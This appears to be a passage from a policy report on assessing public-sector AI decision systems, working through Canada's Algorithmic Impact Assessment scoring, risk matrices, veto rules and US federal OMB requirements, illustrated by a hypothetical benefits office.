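People who have applied for benefits can tell the office what it doesn't know, such as whether they understood their refusal letter, why they didn't appeal and what they did when the money didn't arrive. Their answers are evidence of how much harm a wrong refusal causes. The office should include people it has refused, since those who were paid quickly may have had no trouble. It should ask before it signs the contract, while the answers can still change the design.

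ALTAI's general question on participation is weak because it covers only whether the organization considered "a mechanism to include" a wide range of stakeholders. An organization that considered the idea and rejected it could answer yes. ALTAI's question about workers is better because it covers whether the organization informed and consulted them.

The six items in Article 27 don't include consultation. The data protection half of the combined template has a section for the opinion of the people whose data a system uses. But an applicant harmed by a refusal may have no complaint about data protection, so the office should ask for opinions again when it rates the other rights.

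Consultation works best on specific subjects. In the driver-assistance study, Company X was to involve groups representing elderly people, wheelchair users, ethnic minorities and children in deciding what training data to collect. A wheelchair user can point out situations that the cameras might not recognize, but has no special knowledge of how self-driving trucks will affect employment. Similarly, a job applicant rejected by ten employers could not tell from the rejections that all ten used the same model.

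#### Assessing the whole sector

A regulator could test whether the ten employers' software makes the same errors by writing 100 applications from clearly qualified fictional candidates and running them through all ten systems. If the errors were independent, almost certainly no candidate would be rejected by all ten, but if the errors were shared, about ten candidates would be. These results are so far apart that 100 applications would be enough to distinguish them, but no employer could run the test alone.

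The AI Act provides part of what a regulator would need. Market surveillance authorities will receive the FRIAs, so they could look for models that many deployers use. Under the amended law, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, can request documents from these authorities, which can obtain them from developers and deployers. But Article 27 doesn't require anyone to compare the FRIAs, and ordinary private employers don't have to submit any.

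Questions about jobs and energy also fit better in an assessment of the whole sector. A labor ministry can add up the plans of 50 benefits offices, even if it can't predict how many caseworkers will find other work. The drawback is that a ministry may take a year to study models that suppliers update every few months.

#### Checking after deployment

Monitoring turns a speculative answer into a prediction that someone can check. The office could replace a statement that the model "should not disadvantage vulnerable groups" with "We expect no more wrong refusals among disabled applicants than before. We will recheck 500 of their refusals after six months and suspend the model for this group if the rate has risen by more than two percentage points." It would need the rate of wrong refusals from before deployment as a baseline. Counting appeals would take less work than rechecking files, but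 would miss everyone who gave up without appealing.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* recommends tracking errors, discriminatory outcomes, workload, resource use, security incidents and complaints. It also recommends updating the assessment after any material change in the model, the supplier or the setting, and giving regulators, workers' representatives and affected communities enough information to test the safeguards. Article 27 gives the deployer more discretion, because the deployer has to update its FRIA only when it considers that part of the assessment has changed or is out of date.

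Monitoring works well for harms the office can reverse, such as late payments, but it is a poor safeguard against evictions, because families have already lost their homes by the time evictions appear in the figures. For harms like these, the office could first run the model without showing caseworkers its recommendations, then examine the cases where the model recommended refusing someone they approved. That would reveal some of the model's dangerous mistakes before they could affect anyone, although the office would still have to find out how many of those mistakes caseworkers would catch.

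## Combining the answers into a score

By this stage the head of the benefits office may have dozens of answers, including hours saved, a catch rate, a list of rights at risk, and complaints from applicants. She still has to turn them into a decision. One way is to give each answer points and add them up, as Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) does. The AIA covers any federal system that makes, or helps to make, an administrative decision about a client, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit.

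### From answers to an impact level

The Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments, maintains the questionnaire. The May 2026 edition of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* divides the points as follows:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
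| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

Anyone can look up how the points work, because the Government of Canada publishes the tool's code. Each answer carries its weight in its name, so "item1-3" is an answer worth three points. The calculation has four steps:

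1. Add up the risk points to get the raw impact score.
2. Add up the mitigation points.
3. If the mitigation points come to at least 80% of the maximum, take 15% off the raw impact score. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. Divide the result by 169 and read off the level: up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and anything from 76% is Level IV (very high).

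These brackets have small gaps. A score of 43, for example, is 25.4%, which falls in neither Level I nor Level II as written. A user on GitHub, which hosts the code, reported that people struggled to match levels defined in percentages with a tool that displays points. That user counted everything above 25% as Level II.

### What each level requires

The level determines which safeguards a department needs. The 2023 text of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets these requirements, among others:

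| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, for any refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Final decision | The system may make it | The system may make it | A person | A person |
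| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy Head | Treasury Board |

A Deputy Head is a department's most senior official, and the Treasury Board is a committee of government ministers.

The directive does not forbid use at any level. Even a system that scored all 169 points could go ahead if the Treasury Board approved it, and no score requires the ministers to refuse.

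The government amended the directive in June 2025. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's draft from the previous November, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the four levels and the approvals for the top two. It proposed notifying clients at every level and requiring approval from an Assistant Deputy Minister (a senior manager) at Levels I and II.

### The 62nd point

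Suppose the benefits office were a Canadian federal department and its model had a raw impact score of 90. That is 53% of 169, which puts the model at Level III. The office can deduct 15% from the score if it earns at least 61.6 of the 77 mitigation points. Earning 62 points would lower the score to 76.5 (45%) and move the model down to Level II, while earning 61 would leave it at Level III.

The 62nd mitigation point therefore lowers the impact score by 13.5 points. The first 61 don't change it, so a department with no safeguards would get the same score as one with 61 points. The 62nd point matters in the same way for any system with a raw score from 87 to 99, but a system with a raw score of 102 stays at Level III even if the department earns every mitigation point.

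That one point matters because, under the 2023 rules, a Level II system may refuse an applicant without a caseworker's involvement. If the benefits office took that option, the model's 8% error rate would produce 8,000 wrong decisions a year, 2,000 more than the caseworkers make now. The office would first have to update its AIA because the system's role would have changed. Full automation might score higher, but the office would be starting from a level at which the directive does not require human involvement.

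The deduction also treats safeguards as interchangeable. Safeguards other than consultation are worth 67 points, so a department can meet the threshold without earning any points for consultation. Many design-phase questions are also about what the department will do. Departments complete the AIA again before launch to confirm that their answers match the system they built. This is the right way to check those promises, as long as someone compares the two versions.

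The weights on the risk side also affect the level a system receives. A system with full marks for impact and none in the other areas would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is only Level II, while one with no points for impact and full marks everywhere else would score 117, or 69%, which is Level III. Neither system is realistic, since a department deciding on welfare payments would also get points under "Decision," and systems with grave effects on people usually handle personal data. Still, the questions about data can add more points than the questions about impact, and a system with the worst possible effects needs about 35 points from other areas to reach Level III.

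### When nobody knows the answer

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that don't know the answer to a question to "select the lowest score option for the question." This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. It is incautious for the risk questions, where not knowing the answer lowers the score.

Suppose the benefits office would score 90 if it could answer every question, but it can't answer two risk questions worth three points each. Its raw score falls to 84, or 49.7%, and the model drops to Level II because the office lacks information. A few questions do have an "unsure" or "unknown" option. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes one for whether the training data is representative of clients and for whether it contains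 biases. The question about whether a decision's effects are reversible has no such option, though its answer is probably harder to know in advance.

The instruction has some merit. Departments first complete the AIA at the start of the design phase, when they know least. If they had to choose the highest-scoring option for every unknown, many harmless projects would end up at Level III, and teams would soon learn to guess instead of admitting that they didn't know.

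It would be better to calculate the score twice, once with the lowest-scoring option for each unknown and once with the highest. If both results fall in the same level, the missing answers don't affect the requirements and can wait. If they fall in different levels, as 84 and 90 do, the department knows to investigate the unanswered questions first.

### Where the expected benefits go

The AIA has better questions about benefit than most checklists. In the 2025 wording, a department describes the client needs that the system will address, how well it currently meets its targets, and how it expects the system to change that. It also says whether it considered alternatives without automation and what would happen if it didn't deploy the system. The answers provide much of the information needed to support a claim of benefit, including the baseline.

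But the answers about benefits have little effect on the score. Most are open text, which carries no points. The rest fall in the "Project" area, where answers can only add to the raw impact score, so at most a promising answer could add fewer points than an unpromising one. A system that would save 4,000 people a year from a wrong decision gets no points deducted for that benefit.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a new question on whether the system's effectiveness in meeting client needs exceeds its potential impacts. The impact section of the 2025 wording doesn't include it. Leaving it out was probably wise if the alternative was a yes/no question, since few departments would answer no about their own project. Without a comparison of benefit and harm, though, the score measures how much is at stake, which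 is much more useful for deciding how closely to examine a system than for deciding whether to use it.

### Two published assessments

Departments must publish their final AIAs, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. One from Public Services and Procurement Canada covers a system whose listed capabilities include content generation, risk assessment and workflow automation. The system has a raw impact score of 54, a mitigation score of 37 and a current score of 46, which is Level II.

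These figures fit an older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had maximums of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points, but they don't fit today's maximums. The threshold for the deduction was then 36.8 mitigation points, and the department had 37. Taking 15% off 54 gives 45.9, which rounds to 46. The current score would have stayed at 54 if the department had earned one fewer mitigation point.

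In this case, the deduction lowered the system's score from 43% to 37%, which left it at Level II. At that level, the department had to consult at least one outside expert and publish the review or a summary of it.

The second assessment, in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a model used in handling employment insurance claims, so it is more similar to the benefits office's case. Its raw score was 30 and its mitigation score was 29. On the older scale the mitigation score is 63%, too low for a deduction, so the current score was also 30. That is 24% of 126, which puts the model at Level I. Two more risk points would have raised the score above 25%, and the department would then have needed an outside review and a notice to clients, neither of which was required at Level I.

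The low score may be reasonable. According to the assessment, officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about it. But the directive did not require the department to tell clients about the model, and people who don't know a model was used on their claim have less reason to ask.

### What the reviews found

The Secretariat regularly reviews the directive. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies counted only five AIAs published since the directive took effect in April 2019. They pointed out that it applied only to systems developed or bought after April 2020, that the pandemic had drawn staff away, and that many departments may not have known about the directive. The Secretariat had not disciplined anyone for breaking the rules.

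Bitar and his colleagues work on AI policy at the Secretariat, but their report did not represent the government's official view. They found that the directive did not properly address the reasons for automating a decision. Departments didn't have to publish anything about their peer reviews or complete them by a particular time, and it was unclear when they had to release the AIA. An applicant might therefore have been able to read the assessment only after the system had decided her case.

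The government fixed several of these problems in April 2023. It added the questions about reasons for automation and required departments to publish the AIA and at least a summary of any peer review before launch. More departments also began to use the questionnaire, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) listed assessments from the employment and transportation agencies, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

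The fourth review, which focused on compliance, proposed that a senior official approve each AIA and that departments send the Secretariat a signed summary of how the system meets the directive. The current instructions do refer to departments approving their AIAs. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes another step, a public register of federal AI systems. Officials built the first version from AIAs, access-to-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other records. The AIAs alone would not have been enough, partly because they cover only systems involved in administrative decisions.

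A weakness of the scoring is that the department's own answers determine the level, which in turn determines whether an outside expert examines the system. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that review is compulsory only from Level II upward. A department that underestimates its risks enough to land at Level I therefore avoids the review that might have caught the mistake. The 2024 draft would have had reviewers examine the AIA as well as the system, but this helps only at the higher levels. The Secretariat could catch some of these mistakes by sending a random sample of Level I assessments to an expert.

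### Why a simple sum can beat an expert

There is good evidence that a point system that adds up a few numbers can work better than expert judgment. The classic paper is *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. An "improper" model uses weights that haven't been fitted to data, and it may give every factor the same weight.

In one of Dawes's examples, an admissions committee at the University of Oregon rated applicants to graduate school, and faculty members later rated the students who enrolled. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.19. Dawes then took three facts from each application (undergraduate grades, test scores and the selectivity of the applicant's college), put them on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The correlation between this sum and the faculty ratings was 0.48.

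The sum did better because people, though good at deciding which facts matter, combine them inconsistently. A committee may give a lot of weight to test scores in the morning and to a charming letter in the afternoon, while a formula gives them the same weight for every applicant. Later research supports Dawes. A 2000 review of 136 studies by William Grove and colleagues found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than expert prediction on average. Experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies.

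All of these comparisons needed a measured outcome. Researchers knew how the students had turned out, so they could show that the sum predicted better than the committee. Nobody has shown that AI systems with 90 points on Canada's questionnaire harm more people than systems with 60. Until somebody does, the weights are the opinions of the people who chose them, and the formula ensures only that every department applies the same weights.

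Testing the AIA would be difficult even with hundreds of published assessments. The Secretariat could compare each system's score with the share of its decisions that clients later overturn. But high-scoring systems get more safeguards. If the safeguards work, a Level III system might cause less harm than a Level I system, and the score would wrongly look useless. Comparing systems just above and just below a threshold would help, since they should differ mainly in their safeguards.

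Dawes thought a sum could be useful even when there was no outcome to predict. He described a dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should use. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman had separated the question of values from the question of fact. They identified three things people cared about: how well a bullet stops a suspect, how badly it injures him, and how much it endangers bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each, and the city accepted a bullet chosen using an equally weighted sum of the ratings.

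That sum combined a benefit with two harms, much as the benefits office has to. But it had only three parts, and everyone could see them and argue about their weights. A score built from 106 questions is much harder to challenge.

The benefits office can use Dawes's method on its trial of 1,000 applications, where it knows that 80 recommendations were wrong. It could add up a few warning signs in each file, such as a missing document, an unusual medical condition or a recent change of address, and check whether recommendations were wrong more often in files with high totals. If so, caseworkers should spend longer on those files.

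### The trouble with risk matrices

Many organizations use a risk matrix instead of a long questionnaire. The matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, and each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Several methods for assessing effects on fundamental rights use similar grids. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such grids can rank risks in the wrong order.

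A small example shows how. Suppose the benefits office calls a harm unlikely if its probability is below 50%, and minor if it would cost fewer than 50 families their homes. A harm that is both unlikely and minor is rated low, and one that is unlikely but serious is rated medium. The office then compares two faults in its software:

| Fault | Probability | Families who would lose their homes | Rating | Expected number of families |
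|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 48 | Low | 21.6 |
| B | 2% | 60 | Medium | 1.2 |

The office would fix fault B first, even though fault A is expected to do 18 times as much harm. The error arises because chances of 2% and 45% fall in the same band, while 48 and 60 families fall in different bands.

Cox found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. Its ratings can be worse than random when rarer harms tend to be more severe. AI systems often fit this pattern, since they make small mistakes every day but seldom cause disasters.

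Finer bands reduce the problem but don't remove it, and they require people to distinguish probabilities they may only be guessing. Where the office has numbers for likelihood and severity, it should multiply them instead of using the grid. Without numbers, a matrix is more defensible as a rough first sort, as long as nobody uses it to choose between two risks in neighboring cells. An office might reasonably spend more to avoid a small chance of a catastrophe than the expected harm alone suggests, but it should do so deliberately.

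Canada's questionnaire also uses bands, though it isn't a matrix. For instance, a department rates the effect on people's rights as little, moderate, high or very high. Each level covers a range of scores, so 87 and 126 both lead to Level III.

### Scores, vetoes and written reasons

An additive score lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. This is sensible for choosing between two laptops and dangerous when one of the weaknesses is an eviction. Suppose the head of the benefits office rates the model from 0 to 10 on five criteria and sets a pass mark of 60%:

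| Criterion | Rating |
|---|---|
| Staff time saved | 9 |
| Data security | 8 |
| Ease of use | 8 |
| Cost | 7 |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 2 |
| **Total** | **34 of 50 (68%)** |

The model passes, and it would still pass, with 64%, if it scored zero for accuracy. If she counted accuracy three times, the model would get 38 of 70, or 54%, and fail. The result therefore depends on the weight of one criterion, and anyone who wants the model approved has a reason to argue for a lower weight.

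A veto question prevents this kind of trading. The office could make it a rule not to deploy a model if the trial suggests it would lead to more wrong decisions than the caseworkers make now. With a catch rate of 10%, the model would lead to 7,200 wrong decisions a year, compared with 6,000 now, so the rule would block it whatever its other ratings were.

Vetoes are crude too. This one would also block a model that added ten mistakes a year and saved 16,700 hours. The result can depend on chance. If caseworkers never overturn correct recommendations, the break-even catch rate is 25%. If they then caught 25 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 34%, so the same model might pass one trial and fail the next. A team that knows which answer blocks its project also has a strong incentive to reach a different one.

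Vetoes therefore work best for a few things that an organization wouldn't accept no matter how large the benefit. The fourth review in Canada proposed a list of banned uses that would apply regardless of the score. Its examples included police action based only on a predicted probability of crime, and hidden or deceptive manipulation that harms people. Even these bans involved some weighing, because the proposed ban on real-time biometric identification in public spaces had limited exceptions for cases where the benefit outweighs the risk of harm. Developers of frontier models use a related tool, capability thresholds, to determine when a model needs stronger safeguards.

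The third method is to write down the reasons, as drug reviewers do at the FDA. The head of the office would describe the expected benefit, the expected harm, the evidence for each and why one outweighs the other. This takes longer than adding up points. Dawes's evidence applies here too, because somebody who writes fifty such judgments a year will probably not weigh the same facts the same way each time.

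The three methods suit different parts of the job. The office can apply its vetoes first, because there is no point scoring a system it can't lawfully use. A score can then determine how much scrutiny the project gets and who must approve it, which is how Canada uses the AIA. Mistakes at that stage lead to some unnecessary work or a missed review, and a department can correct them later. The final choice between gains for some people and losses for others needs written reasons that include the numbers.

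### Fourteen hours for each mistake

At a catch rate of 10%, the benefits office's model saves about 16,700 hours a year and adds 1,200 wrong decisions, or about 14 hours saved for each extra wrong decision.

The office's AIA score doesn't reflect this trade. The questionnaire covers how serious it would be to wrongly include or overlook someone, but no scored question covers how often either mistake happens. The office could give the same scored answers whether the model's catch rate was 10% or 75%, the rate at which it would prevent 4,000 wrong decisions a year. The homemade score includes both the hours and the errors, but many combinations of the two could produce 68%.

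The figure of 14 hours is also fragile:

| Assumption | Hours saved | Extra wrong decisions | Hours per extra wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers never overturn a correct recommendation | 16,700 | 1,200 | 14 |
| They overturn 2% of correct recommendations | 16,700 | 3,040 | 5.5 |
| As in the first row, but compared with a shorter application form | 5,000 | 1,200 | 4 |

The last row assumes that the shorter form would save seven of the ten minutes by itself and leave the caseworkers' error rate unchanged.

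Even if the figure of 14 hours is right, the head of the office still has to judge how many hours of a caseworker's time a wrong decision is worth, because no calculation can establish that. If an hour costs $40, an invented figure, 14 hours come to $560. That might be a fair exchange for overpaying someone by $50, but it is a terrible one for refusing a family that then can't pay its rent. The office therefore needs a separate rate for each kind of mistake.

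The office can use the rate to compare different uses of the same time. If having caseworkers read the whole file prevents one wrong decision for about every four hours of work, the office could use 14 hours to prevent three. Accepting an extra mistake to save those hours would make sense only if the office had a better use for them, such as clearing a backlog that leaves people waiting for months without money.

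She may still decide to go ahead. If she writes down that the office will accept one more wrong decision for every 14 hours it saves, an applicants' group can dispute that rate, and an auditor can check a year later whether the office really saved that much time. A score of 68% would give them little to dispute or check.

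## Who answers, who reviews and who signs

If the head of the benefits office asked for the model and also fills in, checks and approves the form, nobody else has to agree that saving 14 hours is worth a wrong decision. The rules for US federal agencies divide this work between several people.

The rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. OMB's director, Vought (2025), set out the current version in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo known as M-25-21. It requires agencies to complete an impact assessment before they deploy "high-impact" AI, which means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memo also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding applications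 for critical federal benefits. The list would therefore probably cover the benefits office's model if the office were a federal agency.

### Seven items and no test

The assessment has to include at least:

1. the system's purpose and its expected benefit compared with the agency's existing processes
2. the quality of the data and the model, and whether they suit the purpose
3. the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and any planned safeguards
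4. a schedule for reassessment
5. the costs and any expected savings
6. comments from an independent reviewer inside the agency who had no part in developing the system
7. the signature of the person who accepts the risk

This list is better than many longer ones. It requires a baseline, and its item on possible effects covers the consequences of both using AI and not using it. But an agency can support its claim of benefit with "qualitative analysis" instead of figures, and it has to compare the system only with what it does now. The benefits office could therefore leave out of its comparison the shorter application form that would save seven of the ten minutes.

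M-25-21 also sets no rule for how the benefit must compare with the risk. Its predecessor, M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), barred agencies from using AI whose benefits "do not meaningfully outweigh the risks." It also required an evaluator who had not worked directly on the system to check that the expected benefits outweighed the potential risks.

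Suppose the benefits office's trial confirms that the model adds one wrong decision for every 14 hours it saves. Under M-24-10, the office would have had to conclude that the hours saved meaningfully outweigh the mistakes, and the evaluator would have had to agree. Under M-25-21, the office can satisfy all seven items by recording the hours and the mistakes, attaching the reviewer's comments and signing, even if no one has concluded that the time saved is worth the mistakes.

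The older test was vague because Young didn't define "meaningfully", so two careful officials could have applied it differently. But it still produced a written conclusion that somebody could dispute. Agencies had to follow M-24-10's practices from December 1, 2024, and Vought replaced the memo four months later, so there was little time to learn whether the test changed any decisions.

M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI if they can't properly mitigate its risks. This requirement covers only risk, so a system with modest risks and no benefit would pass.

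The choice of signer matters more when there is no test. Vought told agencies to let officials accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level" and encouraged agencies to choose the official accountable for the program's results. That official knows the work and will have to deal with a failure, but she may also have a backlog to clear and a promise to keep to her superiors. She must receive the reviewer's comments before she signs, but the reviewer cannot stop her from signing.

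### Ways round the assessment

An agency can avoid all or part of the assessment by finding that a use is not high-impact, running it as a pilot, or granting a waiver.

#### Finding that a use is not high-impact

An official who thinks a use on the presumed list doesn't belong there has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. Under the stricter M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could find that a use didn't belong, after a risk assessment of that particular system, and the officer had to report the finding to OMB within 30 days. Agencies now send these findings to OMB on request, but they still have to publish a summary and justification of each.

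Arguments over whether a use of AI is high-impact are usually about whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for the decision. FedScoop, a news outlet that covers government technology, describes in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) how the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) applied this phrase to federal hiring. Hiring is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but OPM advised agencies in August 2026 that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. It reasoned that the output is not a principal basis if an official "independently reviews supporting data, evaluates the decisional logic, and adopts" the result.

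OPM was responding to agencies it considered overly cautious, and pointed out that the high-impact label doesn't prohibit a use. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, replied that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without making the decision. If AI summarizes a candidate and recommends whether to hire her, the recommendation will probably influence the official, yet the agency can skip the safeguards. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, makes a similar objection to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which has used human review as a reason not to apply the label to its tools.

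OPM's standard is reasonable if the review is independent, and an agency can measure that. The benefits office shouldn't rely on how often caseworkers agree with the model, because good and poor reviewers can have similar agreement rates. A perfect caseworker would agree with 92% of the model's recommendations, while caseworkers who catch only 10% of its mistakes would agree with 99.2%. It would be hard to argue that the second group's own review justifies their decisions to accept the rest of those mistakes. A planted-error test would show how many mistakes caseworkers catch.

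Staff also need time to review. In October 2026, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said cuts made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency that adopts AI because it is short of staff is poorly placed to claim that its staff check every result independently.

#### Pilots

A pilot is exempt from the required practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. The people involved must be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency should still follow the practices where practicable. M-24-10 had a narrower exemption, for evaluating products before purchase and for testing under controlled conditions.

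Exempting pilots makes sense because an agency often can't answer questions about benefit or catch rates until it has run one. But M-25-21 sets no maximum size or length for a pilot. The benefits office's randomized trial would use the model on 8,000 real applications over about two months, and a manager who liked the results could let it continue. The office could prevent this by fixing the number of applications and the end date before the trial starts. To respect applicants' right to opt out without spoiling the comparison, it could ask for consent first and randomize only those who agree.

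#### Waivers

A chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The officer must give the reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency publishes a summary. M-24-10 had almost the same grounds for a waiver.

Agencies differ in how freely they allow exceptions to their own policies. National Law Review reports that the National Archives permits waivers only in "exceptional circumstances." A DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 lets one official, the department's chief AI officer, waive any of its requirements, including its list of prohibited uses. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objected that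 these waivers need no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiration date. The waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the directive doesn't release DHS from M-25-21.

### The deadline of April 3, 2026

Agencies had one year to put the required practices in place for every high-impact use. Besides the impact assessment, these include testing, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a way to appeal and a way for the public to give feedback. If a use didn't comply by April 3, 2026, the agency had to stop it safely.

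FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* names 15 of them:

| Agency | What it reported or published |
|---|---|
| Labor | Complied, and paused or ended any use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Complied, with details for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
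| NASA | Reported that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Retired one of three high-impact uses; gave no information on an appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were Microsoft Copilot products |
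| General Services Administration | Ended no uses; its inventory does not sort them by risk |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Had identified no high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had posted no updated inventory |

Veterans Affairs withdrew four uses of AI, which is the clearest sign that the deadline affected what agencies do, although the department may have had other reasons. Publication matters because it lets readers compare an agency's statement with its inventory, as they could with NASA's.

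Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy had one, in which the chief AI officer waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department didn't classify the tool as high-impact, so the tool would not have needed the review anyway.

Reclassification was more common, and some of it may have been correct. An office assistant such as Copilot, for example, can draft emails without being a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. DHS's changes are harder to assess. FedScoop found that when DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, its border agency moved a mobile identity tool for travelers out of the high-impact category without giving a justification. DHS had also downgraded several immigration tools under the earlier rules, after initially classifying 33% of its uses in 2024 as affecting safety or rights, according to New America's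 *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*.

DHS had also deployed a high-impact tool before finishing its impact assessment. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using the tool, an app called Mobile Fortify, to identify people from photographs. FedScoop reported that the January 2026 inventory showed the agency had yet to identify the app's potential impacts.

Later audits of DHS's AI inventory reached different conclusions depending on who checked it and for what. In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the inventory contained the required information. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the entries give little detail on how well the immigration enforcement tools perform. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory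 Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, concluded that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even minimal transparency standards. GAO's earlier recommendation that DHS verify the accuracy of what it submits was still listed as open.

The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses, but its inspector general found in September 2026 that it had no process for identifying them. The agency was testing a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans and had left it out of the inventory. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general considered the model high-impact but the agency's managers disagreed, even though it could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. M-25-21 lists detecting fraudulent use of government services among the uses presumed to be high-impact, which supports the inspector general, although the managers could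 still have argued that the output wasn't a principal basis for any decision. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to create a process for identifying high-impact uses.

Inspectors will have more to check each year. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

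### Why self-assessment tends to favor approval

Even an honest official may assess her own project too generously. Her office gets the credit this year if the model saves time, but the harm falls on applicants if it wrongly refuses them, and some of them will never appeal. A cautious answer on the checklist may also lead to a review, a delay or a safeguard that she has to pay for. When an answer could reasonably go either way, she therefore has reasons to choose the one that favors the project.

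The official also controls which evidence goes on the form. Suppose the office tries models from ten suppliers on 1,000 applications each, and all ten would leave 6% of final decisions wrong in use, the same as now. The best of the ten trials would typically show an error rate just under 5% by chance. The office would choose that model and report in good faith that it prevents more than 1,000 wrong decisions a year, when it prevents none. A second trial of the chosen model would probably expose the mistake, but she has little reason to pay for one after such a good first result.

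An internal reviewer can catch some of this. M-25-21 requires a reviewer who had no part in developing the system, which rules out the most obvious conflict of interest. But the reviewer can still report to the same managers, and the memo doesn't require the office to show her the nine trials it left out. Canada goes further by requiring at least one outside expert for systems at Level II and above.

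Outside reviewers have weaknesses too. They know less about the work, they cost money, and those the office pays may want to be hired again. It would help if someone other than the project's manager chose the reviewer.

### What an outside reviewer needs to see

An outsider who receives only the finished form can check whether the answers are complete and consistent, but not whether they are true. For the benefits office's model, the reviewer would need:

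- the results of every trial, including those of the models the office rejected
- the recommendations and final decisions for individual applications, so that she can recheck a sample
- the planted errors, and how busy caseworkers were when they saw them
- the method the office used to calculate its 6% baseline
- the contract, to see whether the supplier can change the model without telling the office
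- private conversations with caseworkers and with applicants whom the office refused

Access to the model's code would help an outside reviewer but isn't essential. M-25-21 lets an agency that can't get the code test the system by submitting cases and observing the outputs, and an outside reviewer could do the same.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes a process in which a reviewer interviews people in six roles, from leaders to members of the communities the system affects, and collects the data, code, models and documents. The reviewer then uses a rubric to grade both how the team worked and what it produced at each stage. The final report gives the whole system one of four grades, the lowest of which means the reviewer didn't have enough access to evaluate it. This is a good idea because it prevents an organization from improving its grade by withholding records.

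The researchers tried the process on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large company, where they interviewed four employees. The other was a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven people. They then gave six experts a ten-minute presentation of the process and asked for their opinions.

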